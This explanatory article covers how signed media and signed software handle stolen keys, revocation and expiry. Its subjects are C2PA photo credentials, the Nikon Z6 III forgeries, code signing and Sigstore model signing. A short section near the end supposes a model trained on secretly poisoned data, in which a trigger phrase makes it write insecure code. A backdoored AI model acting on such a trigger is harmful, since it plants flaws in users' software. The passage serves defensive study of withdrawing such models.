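In step 3, a "good" answer issued after the signing date is fine because it means the CA still had not revoked the certificate by then.

C2PA made the online query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. If thousands of cameras shared one certificate, the query would show only that someone was looking at a picture from one of them. But the Pixel 10 uses each certificate for only one picture, so a query about that certificate would identify the exact picture.

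This is weaker than the soft-fail that browsers used, because those browsers sent the query. Soft-fail suits signed files better than websites, as Langley argued, but only if the validator sends the query. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require strict checks, using methods that protect privacy.

The validator should also check the CA's own certificates. If it finds that one of them was already revoked when the photograph was time-stamped, it rejects the signature as untrusted. If there is no time-stamp, it uses the current date instead.

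### Expiry

If the photograph has a valid time-stamp from an authority on the validator's list, the stamped time must fall within the validity dates of the signer's certificate and every CA certificate above it. The photograph then keeps its grade even after those certificates expire. Without such a time-stamp, the validator uses the current date, and the manifest stops being Valid when the certificate expires.

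A faulty time-stamp doesn't make validation fail on its own. The validator records the problem, ignores the stamp and checks the signing certificate against the current date. A photograph stamped by an authority that isn't on the trust list will therefore pass for months, then fail when the certificate expires. The camera may also write its own signing time into the file, but a validator can't use that time to accept an expired certificate, because anyone with the key could write any date.

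An offline camera can't get a time-stamp when it takes a picture. Software can add one later in an update manifest, which adds information to the file without changing the image. If a photographer signs a picture on 10 March and gets online to add the time-stamp on 20 March, it will be dated 20 March. The picture's credential remains valid as long as the certificate was still valid on that day.

The signed data doesn't refer to the time-stamp, so somebody can also replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the time-stamp on an image, and validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement stamp from one can make a picture look newer but not older. Someone could pass off an old photograph of a protest as recent, or move the date past the certificate's expiry so that a genuine picture fails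 validation.

A thief who stole a time-stamping authority's key could also issue backdated time-stamps. C2PA doesn't require anyone to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked, either when the camera signs or when a validator checks the photograph. The remedy would be to remove the authority from the list of trusted authorities, but validators would then ignore its genuine time-stamps too. Every photograph that relied on one would fail validation once its camera's certificate had expired.

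### Dates on trusted CAs

C2PA can attach a start and end date to each CA on its trust list. Validators compare these dates with the photograph's time-stamp, or with the current date if the photograph has no time-stamp.

Chrome's limits on distrusted CAs depend on when the CA issued the certificate, but C2PA's end date applies to when the signature was made. After that date a camera can no longer make signatures that validators trust, even if its certificate has a year left. Pictures with an earlier time-stamp remain Trusted, but pictures without a time-stamp lose that status once the date passes.

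This method would work better than Chrome's against a break-in like the one at DigiNotar. Suppose an intruder gets into a camera maker's CA on 1 July and nobody notices until the end of August. C2PA could set the end date to 30 June. Forgeries signed with the fake certificates would fail because an honest time-stamping authority would have dated them July or later. Genuine photographs from July and August would also fail.

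Before C2PA had an official trust list, it maintained an unofficial interim one internally. In its guidance on the interim list, C2PA says that content signed with a listed certificate while that certificate was valid "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". It encourages product makers to show users the difference between these credentials and ones that use the official list. Under the expiry rules, a validator can apply this rule only to files with a trusted time-stamp, because it can't tell when the others were signed.

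### Who has to revoke

The CA that issued a camera's certificate is responsible for revoking it. The CA/Browser Forum's 24-hour deadline for revoking certificates with stolen keys covers website certificates. CAs on the C2PA list instead follow C2PA's own Certificate Policy, and C2PA says the policy's requirements match or exceed industry best practice. The C2PA specification's section on revocation sets no deadline.

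The policy sets different requirements for signing certificates at two assurance levels, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. A higher level means more confidence that the product signs only what it is meant to sign, which C2PA judges partly by how the product generates and stores its keys. The certificate states the level, so a validator could tell its user that a photograph came from a product with better-protected keys.

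IPTC keeps a list of news publishers' certificates but leaves revocation to the CAs that issued them, under their existing policies. A revoked certificate can stay on the list, so IPTC warns validators not to trust a certificate just because it is listed.

No matter how quickly a CA revokes a certificate, a validator won't detect the revocation unless it queries the CA or finds a revocation status in the file that was issued after the revocation.

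### One photograph, checked several ways

Suppose a camera's certificate is valid for all of 2025. A thief copies its key in February. On 10 March someone signs a photograph with the key and gets a time-stamp. The CA discovers the theft and revokes the certificate on 15 September. The table shows what a validator following version 2.3 would conclude on 1 October 2025 and in 2027, depending on whether the file still has its time-stamp and a stapled "good" answer from March.

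| In the file | October 2025, no reply from the CA or no query | October 2025, CA replies "revoked" | 2027, no reply from the CA or no query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp and "good" answer | Trusted | Rejected, but the validator need not ask | Trusted |
| Time-stamp only | Trusted | Rejected | Trusted |
| "Good" answer only | Trusted | Rejected | Rejected as expired |
| Neither | Trusted | Rejected | Rejected as expired |

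In October, the result depends almost entirely on whether the validator contacts the certificate authority. The stapled revocation response mainly justifies skipping that contact. By 2027, the result depends on the time-stamp.

The February theft makes no difference because C2PA's steps don't check when the key was stolen. The CRL standard has an optional field for the date of a suspected theft, but the steps don't use it.

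Suppose the thief signs another forgery on 1 October, two weeks after the revocation, and gets a genuine time-stamp for it but staples no revocation status. A validator that doesn't check with the CA will grade it Trusted. It will still do so in 2027, because the time-stamp predates the certificate's expiry on 31 December.

### A "good" answer that ends in "revoked"

Section 15.9.2 of the specification, on asking the CA directly, seems to contain a mistake that would reject genuine photographs.

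Suppose a camera's key has never been stolen and the CA has never revoked its certificate. The camera signed a photograph on 10 March and got a time-stamp, but didn't staple an answer from the CA. On 1 October the validator asks the CA, which replies "good" in an answer that covers 28 September to 5 October. As written, the rule accepts a "good" reply for a time-stamped photograph only if the stamped time falls within the period the answer covers, and 10 March is outside it. The next instruction is to treat every remaining case as revoked unless the reply was "unknown", so the validator rejects the photograph.

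If the same photograph had no time-stamp, the validator would compare the answer with the current date and accept it. A CA's answer typically covers about a week, so if the validator asked the CA online, the rule would reject almost any older photograph that had a time-stamp but no usable stapled answer. C2PA probably didn't intend this, because its rule for stored answers also accepts a photograph signed before the answer's period began, and the rule for online answers lacks that clause.

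Another clause looks designed for the photograph in the table, signed in March with a certificate that the CA revoked in September. It lets a photograph pass despite a "revoked" answer if its time-stamp falls within the period the answer covers and before the revocation. Both conditions can hardly hold at once, because an answer whose period begins on 28 September reports revocations that had happened by then, so any time-stamp within that period comes after the revocation. Yet C2PA's security guidance says a benefit of time-stamps is that a revocation can apply to some signatures and not others.

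The rule for stored answers has a related fault. Suppose someone edits the March photograph in October, and the editing software records the current status of the camera's certificate in the file. If there is no stored "good" answer, the validator finds "revoked" and rejects the photograph without comparing the two dates.

Adobe's open-source library for reading and writing manifests, *c2pa 0.85.1*, avoids the main mistake. It accepts a "good" answer if the photograph's time-stamp comes before the answer's period, whether the answer was stored or fetched online. It also accepts a photograph stamped before the revocation date, but only if the CA gave a reason for revoking the certificate. If camera CAs left out the reason as often as web CAs do, the library would reject many genuine photographs.

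Adobe's software also differs from the specification in how it treats old "good" answers. If a camera reuses an answer that covers 1 to 8 March for a photograph time-stamped on 20 March, the software reports the certificate as revoked. Under C2PA's rules, such an answer doesn't count, and the validator may ask the CA. For a photograph without a time-stamp, the software checks that the answer's period has begun but not whether it has ended, so a "good" answer from March can still count in October. Under C2PA's rules, that answer wouldn't count either.

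By default, Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.2* checks the stapled answer first and queries the CA only if there isn't one. If the stapled answer is unreadable or badly signed, the software ignores it and accepts the certificate without querying the CA. The specification allows this because the query is optional.

C2PA may have changed part of this in version 2.4, which is mentioned in the comments of a verifier published by Google (2026). When the stamped time falls outside the period a stapled OCSP response covers, the verifier records an informational code, `outsideValidity`, which isn't among the OCSP codes in 2.3. If a camera reused an old response, Google's verifier would record this code, while Adobe's library would reject the photo. Google's verifier never queries the CA, so it doesn't need the faulty online rule, and it would accept the thief's October forgery.

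## Do C2PA validators catch revoked and expired credentials in practice?

C2PA validators often don't catch revoked and expired credentials. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture. Nikon then revoked its cameras' certificates, but the common validators didn't check for revocation, and an Adobe tool still accepted the picture in 2026. Meanwhile, a genuine image from the Arizona government stopped passing validation within about a year, although nobody had changed it.

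### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The feature was mainly for media organisations and creators who need people to trust their pictures. To use it, an owner registered with Nikon Imaging Cloud, connected the camera to it and imported a certificate. The certificates come from an outside CA, according to *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual.

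Within about a week, Adam Horshack found that the Z6 III would merge an image from elsewhere with a new exposure and sign the result as its own. He first did this with a graphic he had made in Photoshop, and later that month with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Because the camera signed the forgeries with its own genuine key, checking the signatures could not have exposed them.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month, it emailed everyone who had registered. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email. Nikon wrote that the certificates issued since the launch "will be invalidated" and that the credentials on the pictures no longer counted as proof of where they came from, so people who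 had used the feature honestly lost their credentials too.

A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing new pictures until it connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud, when it deleted the certificate. According to the manual, an unconnected camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid, so an honest photographer who missed the email could have kept signing pictures without knowing that the certificate had been revoked. A forger, like the thief in the café, controlled the connection that the protection depended on and only had to keep the camera offline.

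Nikon also switched off its online checking service. This affected all Nikon cameras, according to *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise. Other checking sites kept accepting Horshack's forgeries.

| What Nikon did | What it stopped | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended the service | New cameras getting certificates | Cameras that already had one could sign until they next connected |
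| Revoked the certificates | Forgeries, in validators that check for revocation | Forgeries passed in validators that don't check |
| Switched off its own checking service | Nikon vouching for forgeries | Other sites still vouched for them, and Nikon stopped vouching for genuine pictures |

The tools could have caught the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the C2PA code for checking revocation already existed, but the available validators didn't run it by default. When someone forced them to run it, Horshack's pictures failed the check. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, so he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for checking credentials, to turn the revocation check on by default.

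The forgeries probably did little harm, according to the heise column, because few people were using C2PA at the time. Nikon's suspension of the service was described as temporary, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026, almost a year later, that the service was still disabled.

### September or November?

Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but the CA had probably revoked Horshack's certificate by late September. Nikon sent its email that month, and the forced checks were already failing. In a paper dated 23 April 2026, the researchers also write that Adobe's tool accepted the picture "over six months" after the revocation, which would put the revocation before 23 October. The CA may have taken until November to revoke all the other cameras' certificates.

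The revocation date matters because C2PA intends signatures to remain valid if a trusted time-stamp shows they were made before the revocation. That makes sense for a stolen key, but Nikon's cameras could sign forgeries from the day the service started. Under that principle, Horshack's picture would pass if it has a time-stamp from mid-September and the CA dated the revocation a week later.

C2PA's written rule for online checks rejects such pictures anyway because of the drafting mistake described in the previous section. In Nikon's case, that is the right result. If C2PA corrects the mistake, a CA in this position will need to give a revocation date no later than the launch of the faulty feature, or the corrected rule would allow old forgeries again.

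### What the default settings do

The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes content credentials, publishes the open-source library that c2patool uses. In the group's list of default settings, the online revocation check is off. Adobe appears to have changed this default since, because version 0.85.2, described earlier, does query the CA. The change would help only people whose validator uses a recent version of the library and keeps the default setting.

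The library can also look up a certificate's revocation status while signing and store the result in the file, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* lists this lookup as off by default. A developer who keeps the default settings could therefore produce files with no stored evidence about revocation.

Encypher, a newer validator library, makes no network requests and reads only stapled answers. This helps privacy and lets it work offline, but it could not have caught Horshack's forgery. Even if the camera had stapled an answer when it signed the picture, the answer would have been "good" because the CA had not yet revoked any certificates. An offline validator can catch this kind of forgery only if it has a recent list of revocations, as Firefox does for websites.

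### The security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published their analysis of C2PA in April 2026 and revised it in June. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of the programme that certifies C2PA products.

They also did the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. The user describes the messages that honest participants send and gives the program a starting point, such as "a validator has accepted this manifest". The program works out every essentially different way this could have happened, assuming that an attacker can intercept, alter and resend messages but cannot break the cryptography. If the validator and the camera end up with different information in any of the results, an attacker can exploit the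 difference.

In the results, the camera and the validator always agreed on the statements in the manifest, but not on the trusted time-stamp. This weakness allowed the time-stamp replacement described in the previous section. Someone with one copy of a picture carrying the old stamp and another carrying the new one could work out that the signature existed on the earlier date, but a validator checks only the file it is given.

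Golaszewski and colleagues suggest including time-stamped statements in the data that the camera signs. If the camera gets a time-stamp before signing and includes it, nobody can replace it without breaking the signature. The camera must have signed after that time-stamp and before the usual one, which covers the signature itself. If the two were five minutes apart, a validator would know the signing time to within five minutes. An attacker who moved the second date forward by three months would leave a suspicious gap. The camera would need a connection or its own trusted clock when it took the picture.

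The researchers' harshest finding is that optional revocation checks defeat all of C2PA's security goals, including the basic goal of letting validators detect changes to a manifest. In the announcement of a February 2026 talk, Golaszewski and Krawetz had said that C2PA achieves that goal. The two statements can both be right. An attacker without a signing key still can't change a manifest unnoticed, but an attacker with a revoked key can sign a new one, and a validator that skips the revocation check will accept it.

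Horshack's picture also showed that validators can disagree. Adobe's tool, Inspect, marked its signature valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, marked it invalid. Neither reported the revocation. Verifieddit's result was correct, but the reason for it had no visible connection to the certificate, so users can't rely on Verifieddit to catch other revoked camera certificates. In other tests, users could get conflicting results about whether AI had made an image.

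The researchers blame several features of the specification. A manifest doesn't record which version of the rules its maker followed, so a validator may apply the wrong ones. Validators may also ignore badly formed fields, and one may ignore a field that another rejects.

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, but not a compulsory revocation check. Google also adopted some of the suggestions for its Pixel 10 phones.

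### Arizona's image

On 13 January 2025, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, announced that his office would work with Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic to test content credentials on its images. The announcement, Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), described the trial as a way to help the public, including voters, tell real images from synthetic ones.

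One of the trial's images passed validation that month but failed a year later in both Adobe's Inspect and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site. Golaszewski and colleagues use the image to show that signed media can become impossible to check, partly because certificates expire.

C2PA's rules require that result if the image has no trusted time-stamp. The failure also overlapped with a change of trust lists. On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze the interim list that the Verify site had been using. The freeze should not have made the image fail, but C2PA's promise to keep accepting content signed under that list can't help a file without a time-stamp, as explained earlier.

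Public bodies often have to keep records for longer than this image remained valid. Golaszewski and colleagues cite American rules that require officials to keep election records for 22 months, and others that require two years for political advertisements and 25 months for some financial records. If a dispute over an election image reached a court in its twentieth month, the office could produce the untouched original, but the validator would reject it.

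This failure is easier to prevent than the Nikon one, because software could have added a trusted time-stamp at any point before the certificate expired. But the office would have needed to know that the time-stamp was missing, and the image passed validation in January 2025. Since the certificate contains its expiry date, a validator could warn a file's owner of the date when the file will stop passing.

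### What the conformance programme tests

C2PA launched its conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to certify validators, products that create credentials, and the CAs that issue signing certificates. By May 2026, products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 others had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the certification programme to those for Bluetooth and wifi devices. The programme is meant to confirm that a product creates, signs and reads manifests correctly and works with other companies' products. C2PA tells buyers that certified products must meet published security requirements and demonstrate that they work correctly, and that certification is an independent signal of this.

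Golaszewski and colleagues disagree, because they found that the programme had no defined security requirements for validators and relied largely on what companies reported about their own products. Nobody examined the source code or tested the products. They studied version 0.1, and C2PA may have tightened the programme before writing its description for buyers in July 2026. But Adobe's Inspect and Verifieddit had both passed, and they gave opposite answers about the same picture. Testing validators on a shared set of files with known faults, including a revoked certificate, would have revealed the discrepancy.

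Stricter testing alone would not have fixed the revocation problem, because the C2PA specification lets validators skip checking with the CA whether a certificate has been revoked. C2PA would have to require the check before a test could fail validators for skipping it.

C2PA's guide for buyers sends readers to the Verify site and lists three possible results: Valid, Trusted, or no credential found. Apart from general advice to be cautious, it doesn't explain what to conclude from an expired or revoked certificate.

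### One key for each photograph

Unlike Nikon's camera, Google's Pixel 10 uses each key and certificate for only one picture, to protect the photographer's privacy. This design also changes what happens when something goes wrong.

Before Google's CA issues a certificate, it checks evidence from the phone's security hardware. According to Lynch and Hanna, this evidence shows that the phone is genuine and started up with approved software, how recently its owner installed security updates, and which app requested the certificate. The private key stays in a chip built to resist tampering. C2PA gives the Pixel's camera app its highest security level.

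If Google finds a flaw in the app, it can refuse certificates to phones that haven't installed the fix. A Pixel that stays offline should run out of certificates because each picture uses one up, whereas an offline Z6 III could use its one certificate for every new picture. An attacker who controlled the phone might make it reuse a key, and a validator that checks one picture at a time wouldn't detect the reuse.

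Google would have much more trouble than Nikon withdrawing the credentials on pictures already signed. The CA could invalidate the credentials on every picture from a Z6 III by revoking the camera's certificate, but for the Pixel it would have to revoke a certificate for each picture. Nikon suspended its service after nine days. At the 50 million pictures a day imagined earlier, a flaw that lasted nine days would affect 450 million Pixel certificates, about 50 times as many as all the revoked website certificates that Schanck counted in October 2024.

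Google could avoid this by signing the phones' certificates with a new intermediate certificate every day or so. It would then need to revoke only nine intermediates, but that would also invalidate the credentials on all the genuine pictures from those days.

Google's privacy promise also complicates revocation. Suppose someone takes control of a Pixel and signs a thousand forgeries, and a newspaper exposes one of them. Google can revoke the certificate on that picture, but if its records are as anonymous as Lynch and Hanna describe, it can't find the other 999. This scenario may be realistic, since commenters on Hacker News have discussed a post about fake images signed on a compromised Google phone.

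The Pixel handles expiry better than Arizona's image did. Its secure hardware has a clock that ordinary apps can't change, and the phone uses it to make trusted time-stamps even when it has no signal. The clock sets itself from a trusted source whenever the phone is online and keeps running until the phone is switched off. A picture taken offline can therefore stay valid after its certificate expires, without the photographer doing anything extra.

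Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that the Pixel complied with C2PA's specification, even though its first version left the location unsigned, the gap described earlier.

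## How do signed software and signed AI models cope with stolen keys and expired certificates?

Signed software copes well with expired certificates and badly with stolen keys. A trusted time-stamp keeps an old program's signature valid after the certificate expires. After a theft, the CA must choose a date from which signatures stop counting, and CAs have often acted late or chosen the wrong date. Sigstore, the default way to sign an AI model, avoids most of these problems by using each key for only a few minutes. Its weak point is the account the signer logs in with.

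### Choosing a revocation date

Software companies sign Windows programs so that Windows can show users who made them. Programs, like photographs, often stay in use after their certificates expire. The industry rules in *Certificate operational periods and key pair usage periods* limit code-signing certificates issued since 1 March 2026 to 460 days, down from 39 months. A trusted time-stamp means a developer doesn't have to sign and distribute every program again when the certificate expires. The time-stamping authority's certificate can last up to 135 months.

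When a CA revokes a code-signing certificate, it also sets the date from which the revocation applies. Windows rejects anything signed after that date but still accepts a program with an earlier time-stamp. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) distinguishes hard revocation, which applies from the day the CA issued the certificate and so invalidates every file signed with it, from soft revocation, which applies from a later date.

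Suppose a games studio gets a certificate on 1 January and releases one program in February and another in July. A thief copies the key in April, then signs malware in May and again in September. Every file has a genuine time-stamp. In October an antivirus company finds the September malware, but nobody has noticed the May malware.

| Revocation date | February program | May malware | July program | September malware |
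|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January (hard) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 April | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 September | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 10 October | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

April is the best revocation date, although the studio would have to sign its July program again. But the CA knows only about the September malware, so it might well choose September and leave the May malware with a valid signature.

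The choice is easier if a criminal bought the certificate in the first place, because a hard revocation then harms no honest developer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found code-signing certificates on sale in underground markets for $350 to $1,000. That work also found that criminals had used about 60% of the abused certificates to sign malware within a month of issue.

### Late revocations and wrong dates

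Kim and colleagues collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and downloaded the CAs' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. They needed daily copies because a list gives the date from which a revocation applies, but not the day the CA added it.

They traced signed files for 254 of the certificates that CAs revoked in those months. On average, a CA revoked the certificate 171 days after antivirus companies first detected malware signed with it. The median delay was 38 days and the longest was 1,553. Industry rules gave CAs seven days to revoke a certificate after someone reported the malware, so CAs may not have broken the rules if nobody told them. The true delays are probably longer, because the average leaves out certificates that CAs never revoked.

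The researchers also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had found, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one security company knows of 40 certificates that have signed malware, another knows of 50, and 10 are on both lists, then the second company has found a quarter of the first company's certificates. It has probably found about a quarter of all such certificates, so the total is about 200. The estimated total for any two lists is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *p*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the lists and *p* is the overlap.

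Researchers used data from Symantec and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, to estimate that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates had signed malware, depending on the week. That was 2.74 times as many as appeared in the two sources combined. Because security companies share samples, the two sources overlap more than they otherwise would, which makes the estimate too low.

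CAs also set wrong revocation dates. Over 80% of the 5,410 revocations in the collection were soft. For 132 certificates, the CA had set a date after the certificate expired, so the revocation had no effect on any properly time-stamped file. In a separate sample of 891 soft revocations, 45 certificates had signed malware before the revocation date, in one case 1,019 days before. As a result, 250 malicious files still had valid signatures. The paper's summary gives higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 files, without explaining the difference.

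### When Windows gets no answer

Windows treats a program with a revoked certificate as unsigned, and the security prompt lists the publisher as unknown. If Windows can't determine whether the CA has revoked the certificate, it accepts the program, though under the industry's rules at the time, it should have treated such a program as unsigned.

Langley argued that soft-fail suits signed programs because a malware author usually can't block the victim's query to the CA. Kim and colleagues found that the query could fail without any attacker:

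- 788 certificates, mostly from before 2003, had no address for checking their status. Windows 7 and Windows 10 showed programs signed with them as normal and trusted.
- 13 revocation lists were never available during the study, and 15 OCSP servers could not be reached. AOL, for example, had once been a CA but no longer maintained its servers.
- CAs had added 278 certificates to their lists and later removed them. One CA blamed a flaw that deleted certificates once they expired, which is harmless for websites but not for time-stamped programs.
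- For 19 certificates, the revocation list said "revoked" and the OCSP server said "good". Windows asks the OCSP server first, so it accepted malware signed with them.

These measurements are from 2017, and Windows and the CAs may have improved since. The paper recommended that Windows hard-fail and that developers publish the hash of every program they sign in a public log. A CA could then look up when a thief first used a key and set the revocation date accordingly. Sigstore has a similar log.

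### One signature for a whole model

An AI model is usually a folder containing the weights, some settings, and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces that the model can process. OpenSSF Model Signing, the format introduced earlier, covers all these files with one signature over a list of their hashes, called a manifest. The signing software can hash a very large file in pieces. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

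The software checks a download by verifying the signature, hashing the files again and comparing the hashes with the signed list. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the project also hopes to store a model's description in the signed data.

A publisher can leave some files, such as the README, out of the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the software records which files the publisher left out and can skip them when it checks the model, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. An attacker could therefore change those files without invalidating the signature. A user can also choose to ignore extra files that the manifest doesn't list.

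The publisher can sign in three main ways.

| Method | How the user knows whose key it is | After expiry | After a key theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The signer logged in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft | The signature still passes, because a public log recorded the time | The key is useless within minutes |
| Certificate | A CA that the user trusts vouches for it | The signature has no trusted time-stamp | The CA can revoke the certificate, but the user may never learn of it |
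| Plain key | The publisher has to send the public key some other way | The key has no expiry date | The publisher has to tell every user to stop trusting the key |

### Signing and checking with Sigstore

Suppose an engineer at an AI company signs a model at 14:00. Sigstore's *Threat Model* gives the steps:

1. The engineer logs in to, say, a Google account, and Google issues a token that confirms the account's email address.
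2. The signing software makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA.
3. Fulcio checks the token, records the certificate in a public log and returns it. The certificate contains the email address and lasts ten minutes.
4. The software signs the model's manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed statement of the time, say 14:02.

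Someone who downloads the model in 2030 has to tell the checking software which email address and login provider to expect. The software checks that Fulcio issued the certificate for that address, that the certificate is in the log, and that the signature matches the files. It also checks that the time from Rekor falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The certificate expired years ago, but the signature passes because the Rekor time, 14:02, is before the 14:10 expiry.

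If a thief gets the private key at 15:00, Rekor will record anything they sign as signed after the certificate expired at 14:10, so the check will fail. The certificate doesn't need revoking, for much the same reason that a six-day web certificate doesn't. Sigstore designed Fulcio this way because revocation "doesn't scale well" and publishers find it hard to keep a key safe for years.

All of this depends on Rekor recording the right time. An intruder who controlled Rekor could make a late signature look as if the signer had made it in time. Independent monitors guard against this by checking that the log never changes old entries, but Sigstore's *Security model* says it would be much easier for Rekor's operator to fake a time over a short period.

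### If someone takes over the account

An attacker who gets into the engineer's Google account can get a genuine certificate and sign a doctored model without stealing a key. According to its threat model, Sigstore doesn't handle this case. It recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second login step, but it can't check whether they do.

The engineer can at least find out, because each signature is recorded in Rekor and Sigstore provides a free tool that watches the log for a given email address. A developer whose Windows signing key is stolen has no such log to search. But the tool only helps people who run it. Cloudflare missed the Fina certificates for 18 months even though they were in public logs.

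Suppose the attacker controlled the engineer's account from 3 May to 5 May. Once the engineer regains the account, the attacker can't sign anything more, but the doctored model still has a valid signature dated 4 May. Users could stop trusting the engineer's address, but that would also reject all of the engineer's genuine models. They could block the doctored model by its hash, if someone sends them the hash. Ideally they would reject only signatures from those three days, like a soft revocation with an end date. But the instructions for checking a model let users specify an address and a login provider, not a range of dates.

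A company can reduce the risk by signing from an automated workflow instead of one person's account. The certificate then names the workflow, which an attacker would have to take over.

### How verifiers update their trusted keys

To verify a signature, users also need Fulcio's and Rekor's own public keys. Someone who broke into Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name, as the intruder at DigiNotar did, so Sigstore needs a way to withdraw those keys from every user.

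Sigstore uses The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing keys and software updates securely. In the arrangement Sigstore describes, five people in different places and organisations could each hold an offline root key, and at least three would have to sign any change to the list of trusted keys. If an intruder steals one of Sigstore's keys, the key holders can mark it as compromised from a certain time, and signatures made before then still pass. This is another soft revocation, so the key holders would have to get the time right, although the public logs would help them.

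An attacker might try to block a user from receiving the update, like the thief in the café who blocks the browser's query. TUF is designed to detect this by having the software check whether its list is out of date. An attacker who controlled enough root keys could replace everything, and Sigstore's administrators could not recover.

These updates don't reach everyone. Companies can run their own private copy of Sigstore, and securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a modified version of the signing software, explains how to get that copy's keys through TUF. The software also lets a company list the keys by hand in a file, which the company would have to edit after a theft.

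### Expired certificates and failed checks

Sigstore's way of handling expiry doesn't apply to publishers who choose the certificate method. The signing function for that method, in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, accepts a private key, a certificate and the CA certificates above it, but has no option for a trusted time-stamp.

Without a time-stamp, the checking software can reject every signature once the certificate expires, so genuine models stop passing, like Arizona's image. Or it can ignore the date, which lets a thief use an old key indefinitely. The project's documentation doesn't specify which the library does. Its instructions for checking certificates also don't mention revocation lists or OCSP, so a company shouldn't assume that revoking its certificate will protect anyone who downloads a doctored model.

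Cosign, a related tool that signs packaged software, got these date checks wrong and accepted some signatures made after an intermediate certificate had expired. Corgea's *Cosign considered signatures valid with expired intermediate certificates* describes a signature made at 2:30pm. Cosign checked the signer's own certificate as of that time, but checked the certificates above it as of 1pm, when they were still valid. This was unlikely to matter in practice, since a CA shouldn't issue a certificate that outlasts its own.

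Another Sigstore library, sigstore-go, let developers set an end date for a plain key but didn't check signing times against it, according to Lutra Security's *sigstore-go fails to check signature timestamps against a signing key's validity period* (2026). Someone with an expired key could still sign files that passed verification. The flaw didn't affect systems that use a CA, according to Docker's *CVE 2026 54787*. The model-signing software uses a different Sigstore library, written in Python.

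When a model fails the check, the library raises an error, and the calling program decides what to do. Version 1.1.0 added details about what caused a mismatch. Before version 1.0.1, when a check failed, the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed and returned a success code. A person might have noticed the contradictory messages, but an automated system usually reads only the code, so it would have used the doctored model.

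### Who checks signatures?

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, are "actively adopting" it. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of the signing software, it hoped that hosting sites such as Hugging Face would check each model as it arrived and show the result on the model's page, and that programs such as PyTorch, which developers use to build models, would sign models automatically when saving them.

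It is unclear whether any large hosting site or loading program checked signatures by default in 2026. In securesign's documentation from May 2026, users still have to run the check themselves. Checking by default is also harder to design than signing by default, because anyone with a Google account can sign a model, so the software needs to know whose signature to expect. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the checking step has "no sensible defaults". If a user copies the expected email address from the page where they found the model, an attacker who changed the model could have changed the address too.

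A browser doesn't have this problem because the user has already typed or clicked the address of the site they want. A hosting site could do something similar by recording which identity may sign for each publisher and refusing uploads signed by any other.

Companies can already enforce such rules on their own machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks signed models on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

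### When the signed model itself is harmful

A signed model can be harmful even when nobody has stolen a key. Suppose a company trains a model on data that someone has secretly poisoned, signs it, and learns six months later that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code. The signature is still correct because the company did publish exactly those files. A Sigstore signature is meant to show only that someone who controlled a particular identity signed the file, not that the file is safe.

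For Windows programs, CAs revoke the certificate in both cases, since the rules count signing malware as grounds for revocation even if nobody knows who did it. Revocation would be a poor remedy for the poisoned model because it would also reject the company's good models, unless the CA could find a date that separated them from the bad one. With Sigstore, the certificate expired within ten minutes of signing, so there is nothing to revoke.

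The company needs to withdraw the model itself. It can delete the files from hosting sites, but people will still have copies. It could also publish the model's hash on a signed list of withdrawn models, which loading programs could check before running a model. Sigstore suggests that a small organisation could keep its own blocklist, but the model-signing format has no shared blocklist.

A blocklist would also miss the compressed copies that many people run, because compressing a model changes its hash. Finding those copies would require a record of which models came from which. Sigstore's developers plan to add signed records about each model, partly to automate the response to incidents like this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), works towards the same kind of record.

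### Signature algorithms also age

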